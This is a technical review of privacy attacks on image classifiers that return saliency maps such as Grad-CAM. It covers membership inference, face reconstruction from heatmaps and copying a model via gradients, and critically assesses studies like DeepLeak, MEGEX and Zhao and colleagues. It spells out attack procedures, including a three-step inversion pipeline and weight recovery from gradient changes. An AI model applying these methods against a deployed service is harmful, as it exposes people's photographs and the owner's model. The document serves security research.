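Two practical obstacles remain. Huang and colleagues state that the attacker doesn't need to know the picture's correct label, but their procedure trains half of the shadow models on the picture together with its label. An attacker could use the target model's predicted class instead, but it would be wrong for some pictures. The attack also needs the original scores, because rescaling a heatmap for display removes the scores' overall size. Huang and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which computes its scores from feature maps as well as gradients.

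### DeepLeak

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses only the saliency map, without the predicted class or its probability. It would threaten even a service that hid its probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 0.1% FPR, the paper reports a TPR of 0.95% for Grad-CAM and 6.7% for Grad-CAM++. Both are well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but the design of the test makes it hard to tell what the attack detected.

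Ben Hmida and colleagues first used the usual design, in which the shadow model's members and non-members come from the same distribution, such as two random halves of one photograph collection. The attack did little better than guessing, finding 0.11% of the members with Grad-CAM and between 0.07% and 0.52% across the seven methods they tried. They therefore took the shadow model's members from the target's own training set and its non-members from a different distribution. The higher figures come from this second design.

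An attack network trained this way can learn to tell two collections apart without learning anything about membership. Suppose all the non-members come from a collection of slightly sharper photographs. Many saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, so the difference in sharpness may be visible in the maps. The attack network could then score well in training by classifying every sharper picture as a non-member.

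This would also inflate the final result if the final test's non-members come from a different collection than its members, because a sharpness detector would again look like a successful attack. If both groups come from the same collection, such a detector will do no better than guessing, and a high TPR will be evidence of a real leak. Ben Hmida and colleagues don't name the collection that supplied the non-members. For CIFAR-10, they list 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures for the target, which matches the standard CIFAR-10 split and suggests that both groups came from it. But they justify the new design by saying that a target's training and test data could come from different distributions, which suggests the opposite.

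Running the attack on a network trained on neither group of pictures would have been a simple check that helped settle the question. None of the pictures would have been in the training set, so any success would have to come from differences between the collections. The paper and its appendix do not include this check.

In an appendix experiment, Ben Hmida and colleagues improved the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on new pictures from 45% to 80%. This should weaken a membership signal, because a network that generalises better treats members and non-members more alike. Yet the TPR for Grad-CAM fell only from 6.78% to 5.91%. They conclude that the leakage stems mainly from the explanation methods, but an attack that detected the source of the pictures rather than membership would produce the same pattern. For Grad-CAM++, the TPR fell from 18.0% to 6.12%, which looks more like a real membership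 signal.

The overlap with the target's training set is another concern. An attacker wouldn't normally know 10,000 real members, and if the same pictures appear in the final test, the attack network may recognise them from its own training. Ben Hmida and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with no overlap between the two training sets. The TPR was 0.93% for Grad-CAM and 5.46% for Grad-CAM++, so overlap explains little of either result. It mattered more for SmoothGrad, where the TPR fell from 10.38% to 5.72%, and for LIME, where it fell from 10.26% to 4.6%.

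They also ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result. The best of 20 runs of a useless attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members would find about 0.2% of the members by luck, so this selection can't by itself explain a TPR of 6.7%. But the figures describe an attacker's best attempt rather than a typical one. They can also depend on the shadow model's architecture. The target was MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and when the researchers used DenseNet-161 as the shadow model instead, the attack on Grad-CAM++ found no members.

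The large gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is puzzling too. Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low figure to its use of the last convolutional layer, but Grad-CAM++ normally uses the same layer. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM averages positive and negative gradients, which partly cancel, while Grad-CAM++ adds up only the positive ones. Grad-CAM++ scores may therefore preserve more information about gradient size, the signal Huang and colleagues exploited.

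Some of the reported figures are uncertain. Ben Hmida and colleagues report training and test accuracies for their three target networks that match those of Liu and colleagues to three decimal places, but they used a different architecture for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and five times as many training pictures for all three networks. Six matches are very unlikely under these conditions, so we can't rely on these accuracies to judge how overfitted the networks were. For the undefended attack with Grad-CAM on GTSRB, one table gives a TPR of 0.74% and another 0.39%.

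### How much does the heatmap add?

Only Liu and colleagues compared nearly the same attack with and without Grad-CAM, so their controls give the best available estimate of how much extra information Grad-CAM leaks. On CIFAR-100, it raised the share of members identified from 3.9% to 5.0%, which would expose 110 more people in a training set of 10,000. If one candidate in 100 is a member, the share of accusations that are correct rises from about 28% to 34%. For LiRA on CIFAR-10, that share rises from about 42% to 46%. These are real losses of privacy, but in both cases the attacker could already cause most of the harm with predictions alone.

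This applies to services that return probabilities. A heatmap could add more when the service returns only a class name, but the evidence for this is thin and inconsistent. Liu and colleagues could not identify training-set members from Grad-CAM maps alone, and the higher figures in *DeepLeak* may partly reflect the choice of images.

Withholding the heatmap does not remove the risk. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that needs the target model to return only class names. The attacker computes importance scores herself and uses them to choose altered copies of a picture, with at most 500 queries. The attack is precise because it selects only the records that seem most vulnerable.

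Some images are much more vulnerable than others. Oksuz and colleagues report that outliers and difficult examples repeatedly leak more, so an average increase of one percentage point could include a much larger increase for a patient with an unusual scan. None of the four studies of saliency maps tested medical images, and the size of this effect in a hospital's classifier is unknown.

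## Can a heatmap be used to reconstruct the image it explains?

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a picture using only what the classifier returned for it, such as the probabilities and a heatmap. This differs from membership inference, where the attacker already has the picture.

### Whose picture is at risk

This attack puts at risk the person whose image is submitted to the classifier, whether or not that image was in the training set. A patient scanned this morning can be affected even if the classifier was trained years ago. Membership inference usually depends on overfitting, but this attack does not, because the map is computed from the submitted image and contains information about it even if the network has memorised nothing.

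The term "model inversion" also covers a different attack, which reconstructs training data from the model itself. With a face recognition network, for example, the attacker searches for a face that the network confidently assigns to a particular person. *Re-Thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports an attack accuracy of over 90% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without using saliency maps. Such an attack produces a typical face for that person, not the specific photograph that someone submitted.

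Some other explanations expose training data more directly. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, shows a similar case that received a different decision. If the system takes that case from its training records, it discloses a real person's data, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that training with differential privacy gives no guarantee for the images users submit. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the model, and a submitted image isn't a training record.

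### What a map contains

Grad-CAM adds up weighted feature maps, each of which is a copy of the picture transformed by one filter. If one feature map had a positive weight and the rest had zero weight, the Grad-CAM map would be that feature map multiplied by a constant. An attacker could then see where in a face the filter had responded, perhaps at the corners of the mouth.

Adding up hundreds of feature maps hides much of this. If two filters have weights of 1 and −0.5, a total of 3 could come from activations of 4 and 2, or of 3 and 0. Dropping the negative values removes more information. An attacker therefore can't calculate the picture from the map, but she can learn from examples what kind of picture usually produces such a map.

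Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can reveal more. In the three-pixel model, anyone who knew the weights could recover the picture exactly from such a map. Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved a similar result for linear regression, where an attacker can recover the input without error from exact SHAP scores.

The plain gradient of the three-pixel model is the same for every picture, so it reveals nothing about the picture. In a deep network, the gradient depends on which ReLUs the picture activates, which is why outlines can appear in gradient maps.

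### Reconstructing a face from an emotion score

*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical service that classifies a person's emotion from a photograph, for example to monitor students' engagement in class. It returns a heatmap with each prediction so that users can dispute the result. An attacker obtains predictions and heatmaps from breached storage, intercepted transmissions or social media. She doesn't have the original photographs, but she can query the service and has a separate set of face photographs.

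An attacker needs to reconstruct the photograph only if the map is stored or sent without it. The usual heatmap overlay shows the photograph underneath, so anyone who obtains the overlay can already see it. Reconstruction matters more for a service that deletes photographs to protect its users but keeps the scores and maps.

The attack has three steps.

1. Submit the attacker's own photographs to the service and record the prediction and map for each one.
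2. Train an inversion network to turn each prediction and map back into the photograph, by minimising the squared difference between the pixels of the reconstruction and the original.
3. Give the inversion network the leaked prediction and map.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets: iCV-MEFED, which has 24,120 photographs of 115 people showing six emotions; 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people; and the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. The service identified the person in each CelebA photograph and the digit in each MNIST image. The researchers trained the target network on half of each data set and gave the attacker the other half. The attacker used 80% of that half to train the inversion network and 20% to test it.

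The inversion network starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it step by step into a picture. In the emotion task, the picture is 128 by 128 pixels, but a prediction supplies only six numbers, one probability for each emotion. A 16 by 16 Grad-CAM map adds 256 more.

The simplest version of the attack appends the map's values to the list of probabilities, which discards their arrangement in the grid. Better versions use a U-Net, which passes the map through convolutional layers and feeds the intermediate results directly into the matching layers of the enlarging network. Combining the two approaches worked best. But the simplest version still reconstructed the pictures significantly better than the attack that used predictions alone, and it gives the clearest evidence of what the map leaks beyond the predictions because both attacks use the same enlarging layers.

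### How many people could the attacker identify?

Zhao and colleagues measured success in four ways.

- Pixel similarity is one minus the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares slightly blurred versions of the pictures, with the amount of blur chosen to match how similar two of the researchers judged them to be.
- Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions for which a separate network names the right person or digit.
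- Embedding similarity compares that network's internal features for the reconstruction and the original. It equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

Attack accuracy comes closest to measuring the harm, since a reconstructed face can be recognisable from the eyes even if the nose and chin are wrong. In the emotion task, attack accuracy was up to 33 times higher with a saliency map than with predictions alone.

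Zhao and colleagues show the underlying rates only in charts, but we can estimate their range. Guessing among 115 people succeeds 0.9% of the time, and six emotion probabilities reveal little about a person's identity. The largest increase reported for this task, with a more detailed kind of explanation, was 42-fold. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the rate for predictions alone was at most 2.4%. If that rate was no worse than guessing, a 33-fold increase means that the attacker identified between about 29% and 79% of the people. The ratio is large partly because the starting rate is near zero, but the absolute increase is also large.

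This accuracy may overstate what a stranger could do with the reconstructions, because the network used to evaluate them had been trained on all the original images in the data set, including the photographs the attack tried to reconstruct. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise the faces.

### Which maps leak most?

In the emotion task, the attack did worst with predictions alone and progressively better with relevance propagation, plain gradients, Grad-CAM, and gradient times input. Zhao and colleagues explain that gradients measure sensitivity and contain no direct copy of the picture, while gradient times input contains the pixel values. Grad-CAM falls in between because it includes transformed image content but loses much of it through averaging.

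The attack became more accurate when the service released more maps. Releasing a Grad-CAM map for every emotion raised attack accuracy by up to 39 times instead of 33. The 42-fold increase came from releasing the contribution of each feature map separately. The last layer has 512 feature maps of 16 by 16 values each, so the attacker receives 131,072 numbers, eight times the number of pixels in the picture. Users are unlikely to want so much detail, but developers might use it for debugging.

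Reconstructions were better when the map overlapped more with the face and worse when the map was unusual for its class, whereas in membership inference unusual pictures tend to leak more. The difference is probably because an inversion network relies on what its training examples have in common. The target network's accuracy made no difference, although earlier work had found more accurate networks more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct training data.

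### An independent repetition

In *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (2022), Jeong, Lee and colleagues repeated the attack to test a defence and reported absolute rates. The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate network classified correctly with no defence in place.

| What the attacker had | CelebA, 1,000 people | ImageNet, 100 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
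|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 2.2% | 3.7% | 29.7% |
| Prediction and plain gradients | 10.0% | 12.4% | 37.7% |
| Prediction and Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| Prediction and relevance propagation | 21.5% | 26.9% | 66.5% |

With Grad-CAM, the attacker identified only about 11% of faces, though this was five times as many as with predictions alone. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller increase on CelebA, up to 2.4 times. The 11% may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because the table doesn't show how often the judging network recognised the original photographs. On ImageNet, which has more varied pictures, Grad-CAM added only 2.5 percentage points.

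Relevance propagation leaked most on all three sets, although Zhao and colleagues had ranked it as the safest kind of map. The newer result makes more sense in one respect, because in ReLU networks a standard form of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input, the riskiest map in the earlier study. The two groups may have used different versions of the method, but the ranking is still too unstable to show which map is safe to release.

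The service in the CelebA experiments is a face recogniser, so its prediction already gives the person's likely identity. The map mainly adds information about how the person looked in that photograph. Jeong and colleagues measured this by training eight networks to detect features such as a hat, earrings or an open mouth in the reconstructions. The average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.77 with maps and roughly 0.3 without them.

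The MNIST results show the same distinction. Reconstructions from predictions alone had the right digit 97.5% of the time, as expected, since the prediction names the digit. Adding Grad-CAM raised this only to 98.7%, but it raised the structural similarity to the original from 0.55 to 0.96, so the map revealed how the person had written the digit.

Pixel similarity hardly reflects such differences. On CelebA, it rose only from 0.971 with predictions alone to 0.982 with Grad-CAM, even though the attacker identified five times as many people. A small change in pixel similarity is therefore weak evidence that a map is harmless.

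### Does the attacker need pictures of the same people?

In the standard CelebA test, the attacker's photographs show the same 1,000 people as the target's, because both sets come from one collection and the network's task is to recognise those people. This could make the attack look stronger than it would be against people who aren't in the attacker's photographs.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs earlier photographs of her victims by training the attack on FaceScrub, a separate collection of faces, after removing everyone who also appears in CelebA. The attacker identified 10.1% of the people with Grad-CAM, compared with 11.0% in the standard test, and 20.9% with relevance propagation, compared with 21.5%, so she doesn't need those photographs. But both collections contain closely cropped faces, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work if her pictures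 differed more from the leaked ones.

### When the service returns no map

Zhao and colleagues also attacked services that return only probabilities. The attacker trains a surrogate, her own classifier for the same task, and computes its Grad-CAM maps. She then trains one network to predict the surrogate's map from the service's probabilities, and another to reconstruct the image from the probabilities and the predicted map. This raised attack accuracy by up to 2.15 times and came close to the accuracy of attacks that used real maps.

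The attacker's network computes the predicted map from the probabilities alone, so the map can't contain any information about the picture that the probabilities lack. It still helps because the attack is trained on the surrogate's maps, which mark the regions that matter for each prediction. The ordinary attack on predictions therefore leaves some of the information in the probabilities unused.

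This affects how much leakage to attribute to a released map. An attacker without the service's maps could use predicted ones, so the stronger attack with predicted maps is the fairer baseline. If the 2.4-fold and 2.15-fold increases both refer to CelebA, the real map raised accuracy by only about 12% over that baseline. In the emotion task, a predicted map should be a much poorer substitute, since six emotion probabilities reveal little about a person's face.

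Attacks that reconstruct images from predictions have also improved since 2021. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) describes one that adapts the inversion network to differences between the attacker's pictures and the private ones. A new measurement of what a map adds would have to use these stronger attacks as its baseline.

### Larger networks and newer attacks

Zhao and colleagues used small networks, with two to four convolutional layers, so that the Grad-CAM maps would not be too coarse. Each value in a map covered 64 pixels in the emotion task and 256 pixels on CelebA. Each value also covers 256 pixels in VGG-16, but it covers 1,024 pixels in a network that reduces a 224 by 224 picture to a 7 by 7 grid, which has only 49 values. Such a map probably reveals less about a face, although a larger network's features could be more informative. Jeong and colleagues also used small networks,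 so their results don't settle whether larger networks' maps reveal less.

No one seems to have published an attack that reconstructs images from the saliency maps of a large modern classifier. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2 August 2026, and of the four inversion studies they cover, only the one by Zhao and colleagues reconstructs images from explanations. The other three recover information from tabular data. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues tested medical scans, so we don't know how much of a scan an attacker could recover from its heatmap.

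Research on reconstructing images from a network's internal features has advanced further. According to *TrustCLIP* (2026), image generators, including diffusion models, have greatly improved these reconstructions, and CLIP is especially vulnerable because its patch tokens retain so much detail. These attacks use the features themselves, so they are most relevant to services that release individual feature maps. A single Grad-CAM map, by contrast, compresses all those features into one number per position.

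An attacker could still combine a Grad-CAM map with an image generator, but a sharp result wouldn't necessarily be accurate. A generator trained on faces can fill in missing details convincingly, including some that match nobody in the original photograph. A low identification rate wouldn't prove that the map was safe either, since *TrustCLIP* warns that a reconstruction can reveal private content even when a recognition network can't identify the person.

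## Can explanations be used to copy the classifier?

Model extraction targets the network itself, unlike membership inference and model inversion, which target people's pictures. The attacker submits pictures to a service, records the answers, and trains her own network to give the same answers. This harms the owner first, because the attacker gets a comparable classifier without paying to collect and label the training data. Copying the classifier doesn't in itself tell her anything about a particular person.

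An attacker can use a copied classifier to prepare other attacks that may later harm people. Oksuz and colleagues note that a copy can support membership inference and model inversion, and the attacker can query it as often as she likes without the owner noticing. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, used copies to find small changes to a picture that make the target network misclassify it. This attack was two to three times as successful when the copy was trained to match both the target's Grad-CAM maps and its predictions as when it was trained on predictions alone.

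Researchers judge a copy by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it classifies correctly, or by its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target. If the copy and the target each classify 90% of the pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 80%. A competitor mainly wants accuracy, while someone preparing another attack needs fidelity.

### What one gradient reveals

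A single gradient reveals all three weights of the three-pixel model. If the service returns only the score, the attacker needs three queries, brightening one pixel at a time. If it returns only "yes" or "no", she learns just one bit from each answer.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a one-layer network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. To copy the network, an attacker needs 784 queries if the service returns only predictions, but only one if it also returns the gradient.

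They proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and applies a ReLU, and the score is a weighted sum of the results:

S = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, aᵢ·x)

Here x is the list of inputs, aᵢ the list of unit i's weights and wᵢ its output weight. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient changes by that unit's weights. The attacker therefore moves along a straight line through input space, finds the points where the gradient changes, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other.

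For example, a small network might compute the score S = 2·max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂). At (1, −1), only the first unit is on, so the gradient is (2, 0). At (1, 1), both units are on, so the gradient is (2, −3). The difference, (0, −3), gives the second unit's weights. In a larger network, the same difference could also come from a unit −3·max(0, −x₂) switching off, so the attacker uses the scores at other points to tell the two cases apart.

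Copying a network with d inputs and h hidden units takes on the order of h log h gradient queries. With scores alone, the attacker needs at least on the order of dh queries, because the network has about dh weights and each query returns only one number. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, h log h is about 460 and dh is 78,400, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, and that the attacker can submit any numbers as input, not just real pictures. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to three layers.

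The gradient saves an attacker queries but reveals nothing that scores could not. The attacker can estimate it from scores by changing one input value at a time, which takes about one extra query per value. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,528 queries for a single gradient.

### Matching gradients in deeper networks

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained the copy to match both the target's predictions and its gradients. The attacker knew the target's architecture and had up to 10,000 unlabelled pictures from the same collection.

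With a small convolutional network on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction queries. Gradients reduced the number of queries by less for larger networks. To reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, copies of VGG11 and ResNet-18 needed about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without.

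Using gradients saves queries partly because each gradient contains more numbers than a prediction. Ten gradients for 784-pixel images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions for ten classes contain 10,000. The advantage on MNIST could therefore be much smaller than a hundredfold when measured in numbers received rather than queries.

The attack also depends on how well the two architectures match. Gradients still cut the number of queries needed to about a tenth when the attacker used a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18, but they helped very little when she used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Smoothing the gradients offered no protection, because SmoothGrad maps were practically as useful to the attacker as raw ones.

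### Copying without any pictures

An attacker who has no suitable images can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the copy's outputs differ from the target's, while training the copy to match the target's outputs on those images.

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement changes when a pixel changes, which depends on the gradients of both networks. She can compute the copy's gradient herself, but if the service returns only predictions, she has to estimate the target's gradient with many extra queries. *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) describes an attack that takes this gradient from the explanation instead.

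Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, the MEGEX copy reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a prediction-only method needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%. At 25 cents per query, the price that Quan and colleagues assume, even 2.5 million queries would cost $625,000, and a query limit could rule out the attack.

Services often process gradients to make them easier to read, so Miura and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached about 60% accuracy when SmoothGrad averaged 25 noisy versions of each image, and about 40% when it averaged ten or fewer. With Integrated Gradients, the copy also reached about 40%. An attacker would do better to ignore such maps, since the prediction-only method reached 81% with the same number of queries.

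SmoothGrad worked nearly as well as raw gradients on Fashion-MNIST, as did Integrated Gradients on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder data require more exact gradients, and suggest that making an explanation more readable may remove information an attacker needs. The results on the easier data sets only weakly support this, because on Fashion-MNIST the attack that used only predictions did as well as the one that used raw gradients, and on SVHN even images from an untrained generator produced a good copy.

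The result for Integrated Gradients may also understate the risk. To recover the gradient, Miura and colleagues subtract the map of an image from the map of a slightly brighter version and divide by the relative change in brightness. In the three-pixel model, the contributions are 0.5, 1.8 and −0.4, and making the image 1% brighter changes them to 0.505, 1.818 and −0.404. Dividing the differences by 0.01 gives 0.5, 1.8 and −0.4 again, not the gradient of 5, 2 and −1. To get the gradient, the attacker would also have to divide by the pixel values, a step the published formula omits. Miura and colleagues, however, attribute the poor result to the depth of the network.

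SmoothGrad barely helped the MEGEX attack, but it helped Milli and colleagues' attack as much as raw gradients did. This may be because Milli and colleagues used the gradient to train the copy on real pictures, whereas MEGEX uses it to steer the generator, where errors could build up over many steps.

### Heatmaps as an extra training target

Grad-CAM doesn't return gradients for the pixels, so its heatmaps can't replace those gradients in MEGEX. But an attacker can train a copy to match both the target's prediction and its heatmap for each picture. Unlike a label, the heatmap shows where in the picture the evidence for the prediction lies.

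Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022) trained copies in this way with maps from four saliency methods. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the maps raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. This is one of the cleaner measurements of what the maps leak beyond the predictions, because the attack is otherwise the same with and without them. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two simpler data sets, are probably small because predictions alone already produce a good copy.

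The same group's *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* adds Grad-CAM or LIME maps to an attack that generates its own images. Oksuz and colleagues report that this attack outperformed two methods that use only predictions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but that simple disturbances of the maps changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Either the attack tolerates inaccurate maps, or the maps contributed little.

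In a third study by the group, the service returned no maps, so the attacker derived them herself and kept part of the advantage. This part of the gain comes from using the predictions better, not from a leak through the explanation. The same is true of the predicted maps used to reconstruct faces.

Quan and colleagues compared six kinds of map as training targets for the copy, assuming an attacker who knew the classifier's architecture and had some of its training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 10,000 queries to come within 25 percentage points of the classifier's accuracy with predictions alone, and 84% fewer with plain gradients or guided backpropagation. On a set of COVID-19 images, these two methods and LIME made the copy worse. Only Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap, clearly helped, narrowing the gap in accuracy from 42 to 30 points with 2,000 queries.

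Quan and colleagues explain this by the size of the scores. The mean squared value of the gradient maps was 0.74 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.0022 on the COVID-19 images, where Grad-CAM's was 0.047. They infer that small scores contain little information. But multiplying every score by 100 would enlarge them without adding information. The small gradients may have had too little influence on the copy's training, and an attacker could correct that by rescaling them.

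Newer studies mostly use other kinds of data. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) presents an attack on networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. The attacker trains the copy to rank the parts of each graph by importance in the same order as the target, and uses the explanations to create extra training examples without further queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that this raised fidelity by 11.59 percentage points over copying from predictions alone on one collection of chemical compounds, with a relative of class activation mapping as the explanation method. The gain varied with the network and the explanation method.

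### Explanations as a guide to better queries

An attacker can also use an explanation to choose the next input to submit. She changes the features it ranks highest, hoping to find where the prediction changes. Oksuz and colleagues had earlier built such an attack for tabular data, and found that pixel-by-pixel LIME and SHAP scores were too uninformative for it to work on images.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested this attack by replacing the ranking with a random choice of features in 30 combinations of data set and target model. Compared with the random choice, SHAP's ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points and LIME's by 0.64, so neither helped overall.

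LIME also returns the cut-off values it uses to divide each feature into ranges, and these raised fidelity by up to 41 points. But by default the cut-offs are quartiles of the data, not properties of the model, so an attacker with similar data can compute them herself. Magara and colleagues built an attack that did this and also searched for points where the prediction changes. It used no explanations from the service, yet its fidelity averaged 3.79 points higher than the original attack's. Their result doesn't apply to gradients, or to maps used as training targets.

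### What a coloured overlay still gives away

A Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 contains only 196 numbers, compared with 150,528 signed numbers in the gradient of a colour photograph. If the service also returns probabilities for 1,000 classes, the prediction contains more numbers than the heatmap. The attacker can't solve for the weights as she could in the two-layer network, because each Grad-CAM value adds up hundreds of feature maps that she doesn't know.

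Grad-CAM heatmaps contain information that predictions don't, because they depend on the network's internal feature maps. Two networks can have different feature maps and still give identical predictions. But this information is of limited use to someone who only wants a working classifier, since a copy can give the same answers as the target without working the same way internally.

A coloured overlay removes a little more information, since rescaling hides the overall size of the scores and the colours round them to a limited number of levels. An overlay of the absolute gradients in the three-pixel model would show 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The attacker learns the relative sizes of the weights from these values, but she has to work out their signs and overall size from predictions. Blending the colours with the photograph hardly protects the map, because she submitted the photograph and can subtract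 it once she knows the colour scale and the transparency.

Grad-CAM has already dropped the negative values, so its overlay preserves most of what an attacker needs to train a copy on heatmaps. The attacker can rescale the copy's maps in the same way before comparing them, or compare only the order of importance, as in the attack on graphs. This would probably make the copy somewhat more accurate or require fewer queries, rather than directly reveal the weights. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Milli, Miura, Quan and their colleagues all gave the attacker numerical scores rather than a coloured picture.

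## Do more faithful explanations leak more?

Adding a heatmap to a prediction can't make an attacker's task harder, because the attacker can always ignore the map. In that limited sense, transparency never improves privacy and may reduce it. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) surveys how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, and reports that these aims often conflict but also have synergies.

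A stronger claim is that the more accurately a map describes the network, the more it leaks. If this were true, a hospital would have to choose between giving radiologists heatmaps they can rely on and protecting patients' privacy.

### The evidence for a trade-off

Liu and colleagues scored seven saliency methods with ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, and compared the scores with the results of their membership attack. The table lists the methods from best to worst on ROAD, with the share of CIFAR-100 members the attack found at a 0.1% false positive rate. One variant of the attack also uses an estimate of how each picture's loss changed during training. Another leaves out the loss and uses only the picture's class and the fall in confidence as pixels are removed.

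| Method, best on ROAD first | Standard attack | With loss history | Without the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 5.2% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4.9% | 16.5% | 2.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 5.0% | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.5% | 16.0% | 2.6% |
| SHAP | 4.5% | 15.7% | 2.7% |
| LIME | 4.3% | 16.3% | 1.6% |
| VarGrad | 4.3% | 16.4% | 3.1% |

In the standard attack, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.95. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more accurate map identifies more precisely which features the network relies on, which widens the gap between members and non-members.

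The leakage figures differ by at most 0.9 percentage points, or 90 people in a training set of 10,000. Some of the differences could be due to chance, because about ten non-members determine the threshold and there is only one figure per method. But the attack found 3.9% of the members without any map, so the maps added between 0.4 and 1.3 points. That threefold difference would matter if it were real.

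The pattern disappears in the other two versions of the attack, where the correlations are 0.05 and −0.04. VarGrad, the worst method on ROAD, has the second-highest leakage in both.

The link between faithfulness and leakage in the standard attack also comes partly from how the two are measured. The attack removes pixels much as ROAD does, but records confidence instead of accuracy, so a map that does well on ROAD should also help this attack. A different faithfulness test might even have reversed part of the ranking. When Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the network, VarGrad did much better than a random order and SmoothGrad did not.

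A control in the same study is better evidence for a trade-off. Liu and colleagues replaced the target model's maps with a shadow model's, keeping the saliency method and resolution the same, so the maps described the wrong network. Leakage fell by 1.2 to 2.3 points for all seven methods. However, the shadow model had not trained on the target's members, so its maps also lacked any trace of that training. The attack network had presumably learned from maps that matched the network under attack, so the mismatch would have weakened the attack further.

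Zhao and colleagues provide evidence from image reconstruction. Some of their photographs had a black mask around the face, and some Grad-CAM maps highlighted the mask. Reconstructions were more accurate when the map overlapped more with the visible face. But this overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A network could have used the outline of the mask, and a faithful map would then highlight that outline. A map concentrated on a black area can reveal little facial detail, whether or not it is faithful. Their strongest attack was also often accurate even when the map overlapped less with the face.

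### Unfaithful maps that reveal the picture

An edge detector doesn't use the network, so its output can't explain a prediction, but anyone who obtains that output can still see the outline of the face in the photograph. Guided backpropagation has a similar weakness, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

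The analysis uses a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a final layer of random weights. A filter responds to a patch of the picture only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch's pixel values. If we average many random filters that respond to the same patch, their differences cancel and the average resembles the patch. Plain gradients don't show this resemblance, because the final layer gives some of these filters positive weights and others negative ones. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, so the resemblance remains.

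A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) is enough to show this. Let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with two copies of each. In the final layer, one copy has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. Only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch. The plain gradient is

(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

This is correct, because the two copies of each filter always cancel and the network gives every patch a score of zero. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive weights:

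(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

The result is the patch at twice its brightness, so a patch of (0, 1) becomes (0, 2). The map reproduces the picture even though the network's output doesn't depend on the picture.

Nie and colleagues saw the same effect in larger networks. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine details of a cat photograph, while the plain gradient looked like noise. The trained VGG-16 reproduced less of the photograph, because its filters did not respond to patches that lacked patterns such as edges. When a tiny change to a panda photograph made the trained network misclassify it, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

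These experiments compared pictures by eye and did not include a privacy attack, but they still show that an unfaithful map is not necessarily safe to release. In this example, the random network had learned nothing for its map to explain, yet the map revealed more of the photograph than the trained network's map did.

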